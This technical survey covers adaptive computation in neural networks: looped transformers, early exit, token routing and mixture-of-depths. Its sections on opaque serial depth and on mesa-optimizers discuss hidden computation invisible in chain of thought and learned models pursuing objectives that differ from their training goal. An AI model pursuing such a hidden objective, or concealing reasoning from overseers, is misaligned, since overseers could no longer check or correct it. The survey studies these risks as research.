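# Adaptive computation time, halting mechanisms and variable-depth inference in neural networks

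## Depth, loops and internal search

Adaptive computation refers to neural-network designs that use more computation on some inputs than on others. Most networks use the same amount for everything. A language model, for example, runs as many layers to finish "once upon a" as to produce the last digit of a hard sum. Some adaptive designs answer from an intermediate layer and skip the rest, some let easy words skip layers, and some repeat a block of layers until a learned rule stops them. Others lower a learned score step by step, or clean up a noisy draft of a text over many passes. Engineers mostly want to reduce computation or get more out of a given number of weights. The designs also raise the theoretical question of whether varying its computation lets a network search, which means generating candidate answers or plans, comparing them and picking one, for as long as the problem requires.

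### The fixed stack

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it yields one prediction of the next token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

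Attention works by matching. From every token's current vector a layer computes a query, a key and a value, and the fit between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of that other token's value flows in. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of each vector,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

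where softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the inputs to each self-attention layer come from the layer before it, and a mask blocks connections to later tokens. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model therefore stores them in a key-value cache and does not recompute them.

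Within one forward pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. A 60-layer model has 60 different sets of weights and applies each once, in order, to every token. The architecture fixes the depth, so the model can't apply extra layers to a hard token.

### Parameters, compute and serial depth

A model's size involves three quantities. Parameters are the learned numbers that the model stores. Total compute is the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another before the model produces readable output. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but adding pairs in parallel reduces the longest chain to three.

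Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this idea into a measure. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each, and count the longest path between readable points such as input and output tokens. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable, so in practice they compute upper bounds. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adjusted the definition and gave an approximation for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens:

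$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big).$$

For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 65,536 tokens, the calculated depth is 4,860 operations. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights in each layer but raises the depth only to 5,100. Doubling the number of layers instead doubles both the total weights in the layers and the depth, which rises to 9,720.

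Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between parameter count and depth. Each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one such model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any token, and their automatic calculator put its depth at 4,096 operations. The calculator gave 11,268 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which has far fewer total parameters. They measured the first model at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length, but by their hand-derived formula the extra length accounts for only about 130 operations of the difference.

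Extra parallel work does not always make up for missing depth. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including physical simulation and sequential decision-making, consist of dependent steps that cannot be run efficiently in parallel. A standard transformer can perform more sequential steps than its layers allow in one pass by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text produced before the answer. Each new token starts another full pass that can build on the last one. The whole computation then becomes very deep, but the depth between one readable token and the next does not change.

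### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, and so gains depth without new weights. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, repeated a single block over all positions of a text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the loop in the middle of a larger model. A few ordinary layers, the prelude $P$, first embed the input. The core $R$ is the block that repeats, and each application of it is one iteration. The coda $C$ is a last group of layers that turns the result into a prediction. For input tokens $x$ and $r$ iterations,

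$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0=\text{random noise},\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r).$$

Here $s_i$ is the hidden state after iteration $i$, and $p$ contains the next-token probabilities. The core receives the embedded input $e$ at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step because otherwise the outcome would depend only on the starting point.

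Counting layer applications gives the effective depth:

$$\text{effective depth}=\text{prelude layers}+\text{iterations}\times\text{core layers}+\text{coda layers}.$$

Their model has two prelude layers, four core layers and two coda layers. One iteration gives a depth of 8, four iterations give 20, and 32 iterations give 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132, all from eight stored layers. The depth of 132 is an upper limit on the number of useful steps, because if the state reaches a fixed point, further iterations leave it unchanged. The core also applies the same function in every iteration, whereas 132 separate layers could each learn a different one.

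In a September 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture, examined the resources that looping a model's layers requires. He was prompted partly by unconfirmed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers. His simplest example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its whole stack of 22 blocks twice.

| Design | Blocks stored | Block applications per token | Blocks' worth of key-value cache |
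|---|---|---|---|
| 22 blocks, one pass | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 22 blocks, two passes (Nanbeige4.2-3B) | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| 44 distinct blocks, one pass | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Compared with 44 distinct blocks, the loop halves the block weights but leaves computation and cache size about the same. The cache does not shrink because each block receives different vectors on its second pass and so produces different keys and values. In a design like Nanbeige's, iterations therefore take up memory, although they don't lengthen the text as a written chain of thought does. This qualifies a claim in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which lists the context cost of layer recurrence as "None".

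### Recurrence along depth and along the text

"Recurrent" also describes an older kind of network, the recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each token to the next. Its chain of computation therefore grows with the length of the text. A looped transformer instead loops over depth. Dehghani and colleagues describe this as recurrence over successive revisions of each position's vector, with all positions revised in parallel.

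The two loops put very different limits on hidden computation. In a transformer that keeps a separate cache for every iteration, a token at a given layer and iteration attends only to what earlier tokens produced at that same stage. Each step from one token to a later one therefore also moves up a stage, so a chain of computation can have no more steps than there are stages. This limit would fail if an early iteration could read what a previous token stored at its last iteration, because the chain could then continue from token to token. For $T$ tokens and $L$ layers of width $D$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth of a standard transformer as $O(L(\log T+\log D))$, and that of a recurrent network as $O((L+T)\log D)$. Depth therefore grows logarithmically with the length of the text in the transformer and linearly in the recurrent network.

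Continuous latent chain of thought can build a longer hidden chain of computation than looping within each token. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token, so the whole stack runs again on an unreadable result. A 60-layer model that takes 1,000 such steps builds a chain of 60,000 layers, while Geiping and colleagues' model at 32 iterations stays at 132 layers per token, however long the text. A full-bandwidth transformer, another 2026 design that Raschka describes, emits ordinary tokens but also passes each token's final hidden state to the next forward pass, so its hidden chain can run through an entire document that looks like normal output.

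### Internal search and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for asking whether a trained network searches. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within the system. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most trained networks may resemble the cap, with the training algorithm (the base optimizer) in the designer's place.

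A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with its own objective, called the mesa-objective. One example would be a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and picks the best. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective even when training goes well. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may end up searching for red things. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) notes that without a precise definition it is hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

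Depth matters to this theory because search takes sequential steps. Suppose a program looks four moves ahead in a game with 30 legal moves at each turn. The tree has 810,000 end positions, and a wide enough network could score them all at once. But the program must generate the tree one level at a time and then pass the scores back up the same way, since the value of a position depends on the values beneath it. Width helps much more with the number of candidates than with the length of the lookahead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a formal result that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve planning in Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. Such results describe what happens as problems grow, so they do not rule out a fixed stack of layers that plans a few moves ahead, or one that plays well using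 heuristics learned in training.

Hubinger and colleagues modelled the choice between heuristics and search. They measure optimization power in bits, one for each halving of the space of possibilities. Training supplies $P$ bits, the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy, and the trained model applies $x$ bits of search at run time. Training must spend $f(x)$ bits to produce a model capable of that search, and spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. The best amount of run-time search is then

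$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

If each bit of run-time search takes ten bits of training, so that $f(x)=10x$, search is worthwhile when there are more than ten kinds of situation, and the best $x$ is then the largest one available. The training budget is one limit on $x$. The other, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is the computation available to the trained model. A loop could matter here because it raises the second limit without adding weights.

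Two other arguments in the paper support the same conclusion. The paper predicts that stored state will favour mesa-optimizers, because it gives a learned algorithm more time to finish, though it expects penalties on running time to have the opposite effect. It also lists weight-sharing among the constraints that push training towards compact solutions, and a general procedure for solving mazes is more compact than a list of turns for a long maze. These arguments are hypotheses. The paper reports no experiments, and it expects mesa-optimization to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

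### Many steps without search

A network can use many iterations well without searching, for example by refining a single answer. Geiping and colleagues' comparison with gradient descent describes this case, in which the network improves one state a little at each iteration until it settles. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of optimization includes gradient descent when the system represents the objective it descends, so some refinement would count as optimization. Internal search is narrower and requires the network to represent several candidates, evaluate them and select among them. Geiping and colleagues hoped that their model's state could explore several directions at once, but the gradient-descent analogy gives no reason to expect this.

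The other possibility is a fixed algorithm that runs for longer on longer inputs. Column addition, for example, takes more steps for longer numbers but never considers alternatives. Dehghani and colleagues tested a Universal Transformer that learned when to stop on bAbI, a set of questions about short stories. It averaged 2.3 steps per position on questions that needed one fact from the story, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three. Attention was almost uniform at first and focused on the relevant facts in later steps. The network adjusted its work to the task, but a lookup procedure in which one fact points to the next would produce the same pattern, so the step counts are not evidence that the network weighed alternatives.

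### Three tests for open-ended internal search

Evidence for open-ended internal search would need to pass three tests.

1. Compute grows with difficulty beyond the training range. On problems harder than any in training, the network uses more iterations and the extra iterations raise accuracy.
2. The hidden states represent alternatives. Partway through, an observer can find two or more candidate answers or plans in them, ideally with some trace of how each one scores.
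3. Interventions on those states change the answer. If an experimenter raises the score of a rejected candidate, the network outputs that candidate.

The test of growing compute is not enough on its own, because column addition can pass it. When an operator rather than the network sets the number of iterations, the comparable evidence is that performance on harder problems keeps improving with more iterations after performance on easy ones has levelled off.

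Researchers usually look for alternatives in the hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a state. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. It can also miss candidates in a form nobody thought to look for, so a negative result is weak evidence. Interventions can test whether the network uses the information, but the change must be specific, because adding noise to a state often changes the answer too and shows only that the state matters. If the network is searching, it should be possible to predict which new answer a specific change will produce.

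A network could represent alternatives and respond to interventions as predicted, yet gain nothing from running more iterations than it was trained with. This would still be real search, but with a fixed horizon, and an ordinary transformer with enough layers could in principle do the same.

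## Early exit: stopping partway through a fixed stack of layers

Early exit lets a network with an ordinary stack of layers stop before the last one. (*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses the same term for cutting a written chain of thought short, which is a different technique.)

### Exits, confidence and a threshold

An early-exit network has an output head at every layer where it may stop. Each head is a small classifier that turns the hidden state at that layer into probabilities for the possible answers. Training usually minimises a weighted sum of the losses at all $N$ exits,

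$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n L_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss at exit $n$ and $\alpha_n$ is its weight. Designers choose these weights differently. The speech system in *Fast Intent Classification for Spoken Language Understanding* (2019) gives early exits more weight, to encourage stopping there. The language models described below give later exits more weight, which protects the quality of the full network.

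At inference the network runs to its first exit and measures its confidence there. *BranchyNet* (2017), which added side branches to standard classifiers, used entropy as the measure. *DistrEE* (2025), a later system for small devices, gives the formula as

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_{c}\hat y_c\log \hat y_c,$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the probability of answer $c$. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. If the entropy is below a preset threshold, the network outputs its answer and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next exit. Other signals include the top probability, the margin between the top two answers, and agreement between successive exits. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, count all of these as cheap alternatives to a trained stopping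 rule.

As an invented example, take a 32-layer language model with exits after layers 8, 16 and 24, which stops when the top probability reaches 0.90. For one token the top probability is 0.41 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.93 at layer 24, so the token exits at layer 24. Over ten tokens the exits might fall like this:

| Exit layer | Tokens | Layers run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 |
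| 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 32 (full stack) | 2 | 64 |
| Total | 10 | 168 |

The average depth is 168 / 10 = 16.8 layers, or 52.5% of the stack. If only the layers took time, the model would run 32 / 16.8 = 1.9 times as fast. The actual speedup is smaller, because the heads also take time and later tokens may need results from layers that earlier tokens skipped.

Early exits started in image classification. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2017) built an architecture around them so that the network could answer whenever its computing budget ran out. DeeBERT (2020) added entropy-based exits to BERT, a transformer that classifies text. The depth-adaptive transformer, from the same year, applied early exits to translation, where the model produces many tokens and each can exit at a different depth. According to *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues,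 2024), the depth-adaptive transformer had a separate head for every decoder layer, and its experiments compared using one exit depth per sentence with using one per token. It also had small extra layers trained to choose the exit, similar to learned halting.

### Overthinking

Early exit can raise accuracy as well as save time. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call it "overthinking" when a network reaches the correct answer before its last layer. The remaining layers then waste computation and sometimes replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

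To measure this, they attached six internal classifiers to each of four standard image networks, at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total computation. In one version they froze the original weights and trained only the new classifiers, so the original predictions did not change. They tested on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images did not need the full depth, compared with 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. Stopping at each image's first correct prediction would have cut average computation by 73%, 55% and 40% respectively.

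The harmful cases were also common. The VGG-16 network classified 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, and for another 16% its final answer was wrong even though at least one internal classifier was right. In one example, the first classifier recognised a banana from its overall shape, but the final layer relied on the exposed top of the fruit and output "ice cream".

That 16% overstates what a better stopping rule could recover, because it counts an image as correct if any of the seven classifiers gets it right, and seven imperfect classifiers will together cover more images than one. With a rule that can be used in practice, exiting when the top probability passes a threshold, the frozen VGG-16 improved only from 58.6% to 60.4%. The correct early answers that later layers changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so most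 of those images continued past the exits. Early exits reduced computation more reliably than they improved accuracy. When Kaya and colleagues trained the whole network jointly with its exits, it often matched or beat the original network's accuracy with half the computation on the two CIFAR datasets.

Language models also change their top prediction between layers. Elhoushi and colleagues applied the output head to every layer of Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. For one token, "range" was the top prediction from layer 7, other tokens replaced it between layers 22 and 26, and then it returned. These changes are not evidence that the network compared the tokens. On average, the tokens in this example needed 23.45 of 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule with no overhead would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

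### Confident adaptive language modeling

Text generation makes the threshold harder to choose, because a single wrong exit can change the rest of the text. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* with CALM, which chooses the per-token threshold from a limit on how far the whole output may change. They tested it on T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. Only the decoder exits early.

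They compared three confidence measures:

- The softmax response is the difference between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the states of two successive layers. It needs no extra parameters.
- The exit classifier is a small linear layer, trained with the rest of the model frozen, that predicts whether the current top token matches the one the full model would choose.

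Errors near the start of a text do more damage because more tokens follow them. The threshold can therefore start high and fall as the output grows:

$$\lambda_t=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(0.9\,\lambda+0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the base threshold, $t$ the token's position, $N$ the maximum output length and $\tau$ the speed of the decline.

To set $\lambda$, the user picks a tolerance $\delta$ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. CALM then guarantees

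$$P\big(E[D(Y_{\text{early}},Y_{\text{full}})]\le\delta\big)\ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the difference and $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of failure, 5% in the experiments. Calibration begins with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it runs $n$ sample prompts, measures the average difference $\hat E$, and computes a bound on the probability of seeing so small a difference if the true average were above $\delta$:

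$$p=e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\,\delta-\hat E))^2}.$$

If $p$ is at most $\epsilon$, the threshold passes and calibration tests a lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. For example, with 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, a measured difference of 0.06 gives $p=0.041$ and passes, but 0.07 gives $p=0.165$ and fails. The experiments used a somewhat tighter bound.

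The softmax response allowed the earliest exits in most settings:

| Task | Layers used of 8, and speed-up, at tolerance 0.1 | The same at tolerance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73, 1.41× | 2.62, 2.57× |
| English–French translation | 3.35, 2.01× | 1.76, 2.83× |
| Question answering | 1.65, 1.63× | 1.03, 1.88× |

Schuster and colleagues estimated these speed-ups from timings on Google's TPU chips. Question answering gained little time despite its very early exits. Its answers average only five tokens, so the encoder takes up much of the running time. CALM can also limit the loss in quality measured against human-written reference texts, which is often a looser requirement. Under this requirement, summarization reached a speed-up of 3.53× with an average of 1.73 layers.

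Using fewer layers sometimes increased the amount of arithmetic. For summaries at tolerance 0.1, the softmax response more than doubled the decoder's operations, because it computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary after every layer. The method still saved time, since the next layer can start during that calculation. The exit classifier used more layers, an average of 7.16, but reached the same speed-up with slightly fewer operations than the full model. Hidden-state saturation saved nothing in that setting.

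CALM's guarantee covers the average over prompts like those used for calibration, so individual outputs can differ more. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to other kinds of input. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tuned exits for a 28-layer text encoder on familiar inputs and then ran it on public test sets. Confidence was lower there, so few inputs reached the threshold and the average depth was 27.0 layers. This mismatch only reduced the speedup, but misplaced high confidence would have reduced accuracy.

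### Missing keys and values

In a transformer, a token that exits early can leave every later token without some of the keys and values its attention needs. Suppose that in the 32-layer example one token exits at layer 8 and the next continues to layer 24. At layers 9 to 24, the second token's attention needs the first token's keys and values, but the model never ran those layers for the first token. *River-LLM* (2026) describes this gap as the fundamental difference between early exit in language models and in other networks.

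The simplest repair, which CALM took from the depth-adaptive transformer, is to copy the exiting token's hidden state to all the skipped layers. Each layer then computes a key and a value from the copy with its own weights. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an ideal stopping rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's. The decoder used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. When they copied the already computed keys and values instead, the score dropped to 23.02, probably because each layer has its own projections, so a key from one layer does not match the queries of another.

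State copying requires a small amount of computation for each skipped layer. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026), which applies early exit to a robot-control model, reports that each skipped layer still runs a normalisation, two projections and a rotation that encodes position, but omits attention and the feed-forward network. The computer must also load part of each skipped layer's weights. *FlexEE* (2026) avoids this loading for models too large for the processor's memory, where loading weights takes much of the time.

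Synchronized parallel decoding computes the missing keys exactly. In FREE, the 2023 system that introduced it, tokens that exit early wait until a later token needs the deep layers, then all go through those layers together. This saves little arithmetic, because most tokens eventually run the full stack, but it saves time because the processor can load each layer's weights once for several tokens. SkipDecode instead requires later tokens to exit no deeper than earlier ones, so the keys they need always exist. But a hard token late in the text cannot use more layers than the tokens before it.

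### LayerSkip and self-speculative decoding

LayerSkip, by Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta, uses early exit to draft text that the full model then checks. It first trains the model to make usable predictions from shallow layers. This training randomly skips layers, skipping later ones more often. It also teaches one shared output head to predict from every layer, so the model needs no additional heads.

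To generate text, the first $E$ layers draft several tokens one after another. The remaining layers then process the whole draft in one parallel pass. The model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's choice, and resumes drafting. The parallel pass reuses the cached keys and values from the first $E$ layers and adds those of the later layers, so the cache has entries from every layer for each accepted token.

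On news summaries, Llama 2 7B produced 62.7 tokens per second at full depth. Exiting every token at layer 8 of 32 raised this to 232.4, but the ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching word pairs, fell from 0.079 to 0.012. Self-speculative decoding, which checks the early-exit tokens with the remaining layers, scored 0.078 at 127.9 tokens per second, which the paper reports as a 1.86× speed-up. Across models and tasks, the speed-ups ranged from 1.34× to 2.16×. This method maintains quality by passing every accepted token through all the layers, so depth no longer varies between tokens.

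### Tests on current language models

CALM's large savings came from a small 2022 model with a trained head at each layer. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested newer models without retraining them. Their stopping rule used advance knowledge of the final layer's output to stop each token at the first layer whose scores over the vocabulary were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most about five points of accuracy. They used 100 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

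| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, but they apply only to this stopping rule. The rule requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary, even though matching the top token is enough. In the example above, which used top-token agreement, Llama 1 could skip about a quarter of its layers. The decline across generations is uneven. On the paper's score for early-exit suitability, GPT-OSS 20B ranks highest at 0.59, and the Qwen models improve from 0.36 to 0.51 between versions 2 and 3.

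Other evidence supports the finding that ordinary training makes intermediate layers harder to use as exits. Wei and colleagues found that in Pythia, an open language model, the middle layers' outputs grew less like the final output as training went on. On Wikipedia text, Elhoushi and colleagues measured a middle-layer perplexity (roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between) of 1,900 for Llama 2 7B and 110,000 for Llama 3 8B. LayerSkip training reduced the Llama 3 figure to 12.2, but the model's full-depth MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 60.5. Some of that loss may come from the additional training data rather than the exits.

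Confidence thresholds also let bad tokens through in these models because, as *SpecBound* (2026) reports, shallow layers are often confident but wrong. The paper also finds that early-exit methods that preserve the full model's output have been slower than drafting with a separate small model. When a server generates texts in a batch, tokens that exit early may also have to wait for the slowest one. Early exit still saves time in models trained for it, mainly for drafting text, but CALM's large reductions in depth have not carried over to current models used as released.

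### The fixed maximum depth

Early exit can only remove layers from a stack whose depth the designers fixed before training, however good the stopping rule is. In the 32-layer example, raising the confidence threshold can increase the average depth to at most 32. Harder inputs can use more layers up to that limit, but a problem harder than any in training gets no more computation than the original network would have given it. Early exit therefore fails the first test for open-ended search. When stopping early improves accuracy, as in Kaya and colleagues' image networks, it recovers an answer the network had already computed. CALM's rule also accepts the last layer's top token at any confidence. In the example, the model outputs its layer-32 prediction for the two hardest tokens even if their top probability never reached 0.90.

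## Routing tokens past layers: mixture-of-depths and mixture-of-recursions

Token routing can skip layers anywhere in the stack, whereas early exit skips only a token's last layers. At certain layers, a small trained scorer, called the router, selects which tokens the layer processes. The other tokens skip that layer but can still be processed by the next one.

### Mixture-of-depths

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, developed this kind of routing for language models. In their design a block is one transformer layer. Before training, the designer gives each routed block a capacity $k$, the number of tokens it will process from each sequence. The block then works in four steps:

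1. The router multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by a learned weight vector $w$ to get a score, $r_i=w^{T}x_i$.
2. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores enter the block.
3. Attention runs among those $k$ tokens only, and the feed-forward network transforms each of them.
4. The block multiplies each result by the token's score and adds it to the token's vector. All other tokens keep their vectors unchanged.

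As a formula,

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} r_i\,f_i(\tilde X)+x_i & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } k,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde X$ is the set of selected tokens and $f_i(\tilde X)$ is the block's output for token $i$.

The router can learn because its score $r_i$ multiplies the block's output, so the score directly affects the prediction. Selection alone provides no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a score usually leaves the top $k$ unchanged. With the multiplication, training raises the score when a larger contribution from the block would have improved the prediction.

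Take an invented example of eight tokens and a capacity of two:

| Token | The | two | sides | signed | the | treaty | in | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Path | around | around | around | through | around | around | through | around |

The feed-forward network runs on two tokens instead of eight, a quarter of the usual work. Attention compares each selected token with every selected token, including itself, which takes 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons instead of 8 × 8 = 64, about 6% as many. If routed blocks alternate with ordinary ones, each pair runs the feed-forward network 8 + 2 = 10 times instead of 16, a saving of 37.5%.

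A token that skips a block leaves no key or value there for later tokens to attend to. Early exit creates the same gap, but here the model trains with it from the start. A token's score therefore reflects more than the difficulty of its own prediction, because an easy token may still be worth processing if later tokens need to attend to it.

### Selecting tokens during generation

Top-$k$ selection is not causal, because the decision about one token depends on later tokens. This causes no trouble in training, when the whole text is available to rank, but it does in generation. After the first six tokens of the example, "signed" and "sides" have the two highest scores. Then "in" arrives with a score of 0.9 and pushes "sides" out of the top two, but the model had to decide about "sides" four tokens earlier.

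Raposo and colleagues tested two fixes, both of which replace the ranking with a yes-or-no decision that uses only the current token's vector:

- An auxiliary loss trains the router itself to put selected tokens above 0.5 (after a sigmoid, which squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1) and the others below. In generation the block processes any token above 0.5. The extra loss affected the language-modelling objective by about 0.2–0.3%.
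- A second small network learns to predict whether a token would make the top $k$. Its training sends no gradient into the main model, so it leaves the language-modelling objective alone.

The predictor exceeded 97% accuracy soon after training began. On 500 million tokens of held-out text, replacing top-$k$ selection with the predictor reduced performance only slightly.

### Equal-compute experiments

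Raposo and colleagues first searched for the best settings on sequences of 2,048 tokens, trying capacities from 12.5% to 95% of the sequence, with routing in every block or every other block. The best design routed every other block and let only 256 tokens (12.5%) through each routed block. An average token then passes through 1.125 of every two blocks, about 56% of the stack.

With those settings they trained models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters, and ordinary transformers for comparison, on budgets of $6\times10^{18}$, $2\times10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations. For equal training compute, mixture-of-depths improved the training objective by up to 1.5%. At the smallest budget, a 220-million-parameter mixture-of-depths model slightly beat the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and ran each training step more than 60% faster. Routing tokens at random did drastically worse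 than both mixture-of-depths and the ordinary transformer, so the choice of tokens matters.

The best-performing version at each compute budget used as many operations per forward pass as the best ordinary transformer. Getting the full gain in quality therefore means using the saved computation for a bigger model, and Raposo and colleagues found that adding layers worked better than widening them. A smaller model can instead run faster than the ordinary transformer at about the same quality.

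### Retests and successors

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *X-MoD*, retrained mixture-of-depths as a baseline for their own design. They matched models on training compute and on active size, the average number of parameters a token passes through. Lower loss is better:

| Active size | Ordinary | Mixture-of-depths | Mixture-of-experts | X-MoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556M | 2.773 | 2.692 | 2.564 | 2.549 |
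| 936M | 2.635 | 2.570 | 2.445 | 2.427 |
| 1.65B | 2.531 | 2.502 | 2.367 | 2.359 |

Mixture-of-depths beat the ordinary model each time, but its lead shrank from 0.081 to 0.029 as the models grew, and it stored about 60% more parameters. The replication may also be inexact, because Dong and colleagues describe the original router score as scaling only the feed-forward output, whereas the formula in Raposo and colleagues' paper scales the attention output too.

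Mixture-of-experts did better partly because it can store many more parameters for the same active size. Mixture-of-depths is limited in this respect because half of its blocks process every token. If each routed block processes one token in $K$, the ratio of stored to active parameters is $2K/(K+1)$, which is 1.78 for $K=8$ and always below 2. X-MoD exceeds this limit by stacking many routed blocks between ordinary ones. In the version shown here, 32 routed blocks precede each ordinary block, and an average token passes through four of the 32.

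Long runs of routed blocks tend to select the same few tokens repeatedly, so X-MoD lowers a token's score each time a block selects it and resets the penalty at the next ordinary block. Raising $K$ makes routing sparser, which lowers loss at first but eventually raises it because each routed block processes less of the text.

Existing models are harder to convert. *What Layers When* describes router-based mixture-of-depths models as unstable and in need of extensive retraining, and instead adds smooth gates to pretrained models. On long reasoning tasks, this saved up to 15% of compute while keeping over 90% of the baseline accuracy, though the saving is modest if accuracy fell by close to a tenth. *Attention Is All You Need For Mixture-of-Depths Routing* (2024) drops the separate router and computes the scores from the attention maps of earlier layers. It applies this to image models, which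 have no causality problem because they receive the whole image at once.

### Mixture-of-recursions

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied routing to a looped transformer. A router sets how many times each token passes through the shared core, which sits between a one-layer prelude and a one-layer coda. One version has a ten-layer core and up to three iterations, for a maximum depth of 1 + 3 × 10 + 1 = 32 layers. They compared two ways of routing.

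In expert-choice routing, each iteration selects its own top $k$ from the tokens still active. With three iterations, all tokens run the first, two-thirds run the second and one-third run the third, so a token runs two iterations on average. A token that drops out cannot return, whereas in mixture-of-depths it can. This method has the same causality problem, and the fix that worked best was an auxiliary loss on the router.

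In token-choice routing, the router reads each token's vector once, after the prelude, and assigns the token one, two or three iterations. No token's assignment depends on later tokens. But most tokens can end up at the same depth, so training adds a balancing loss that pushes towards an equal split across depths. Even with this loss, the split often stayed uneven for nearly half of training.

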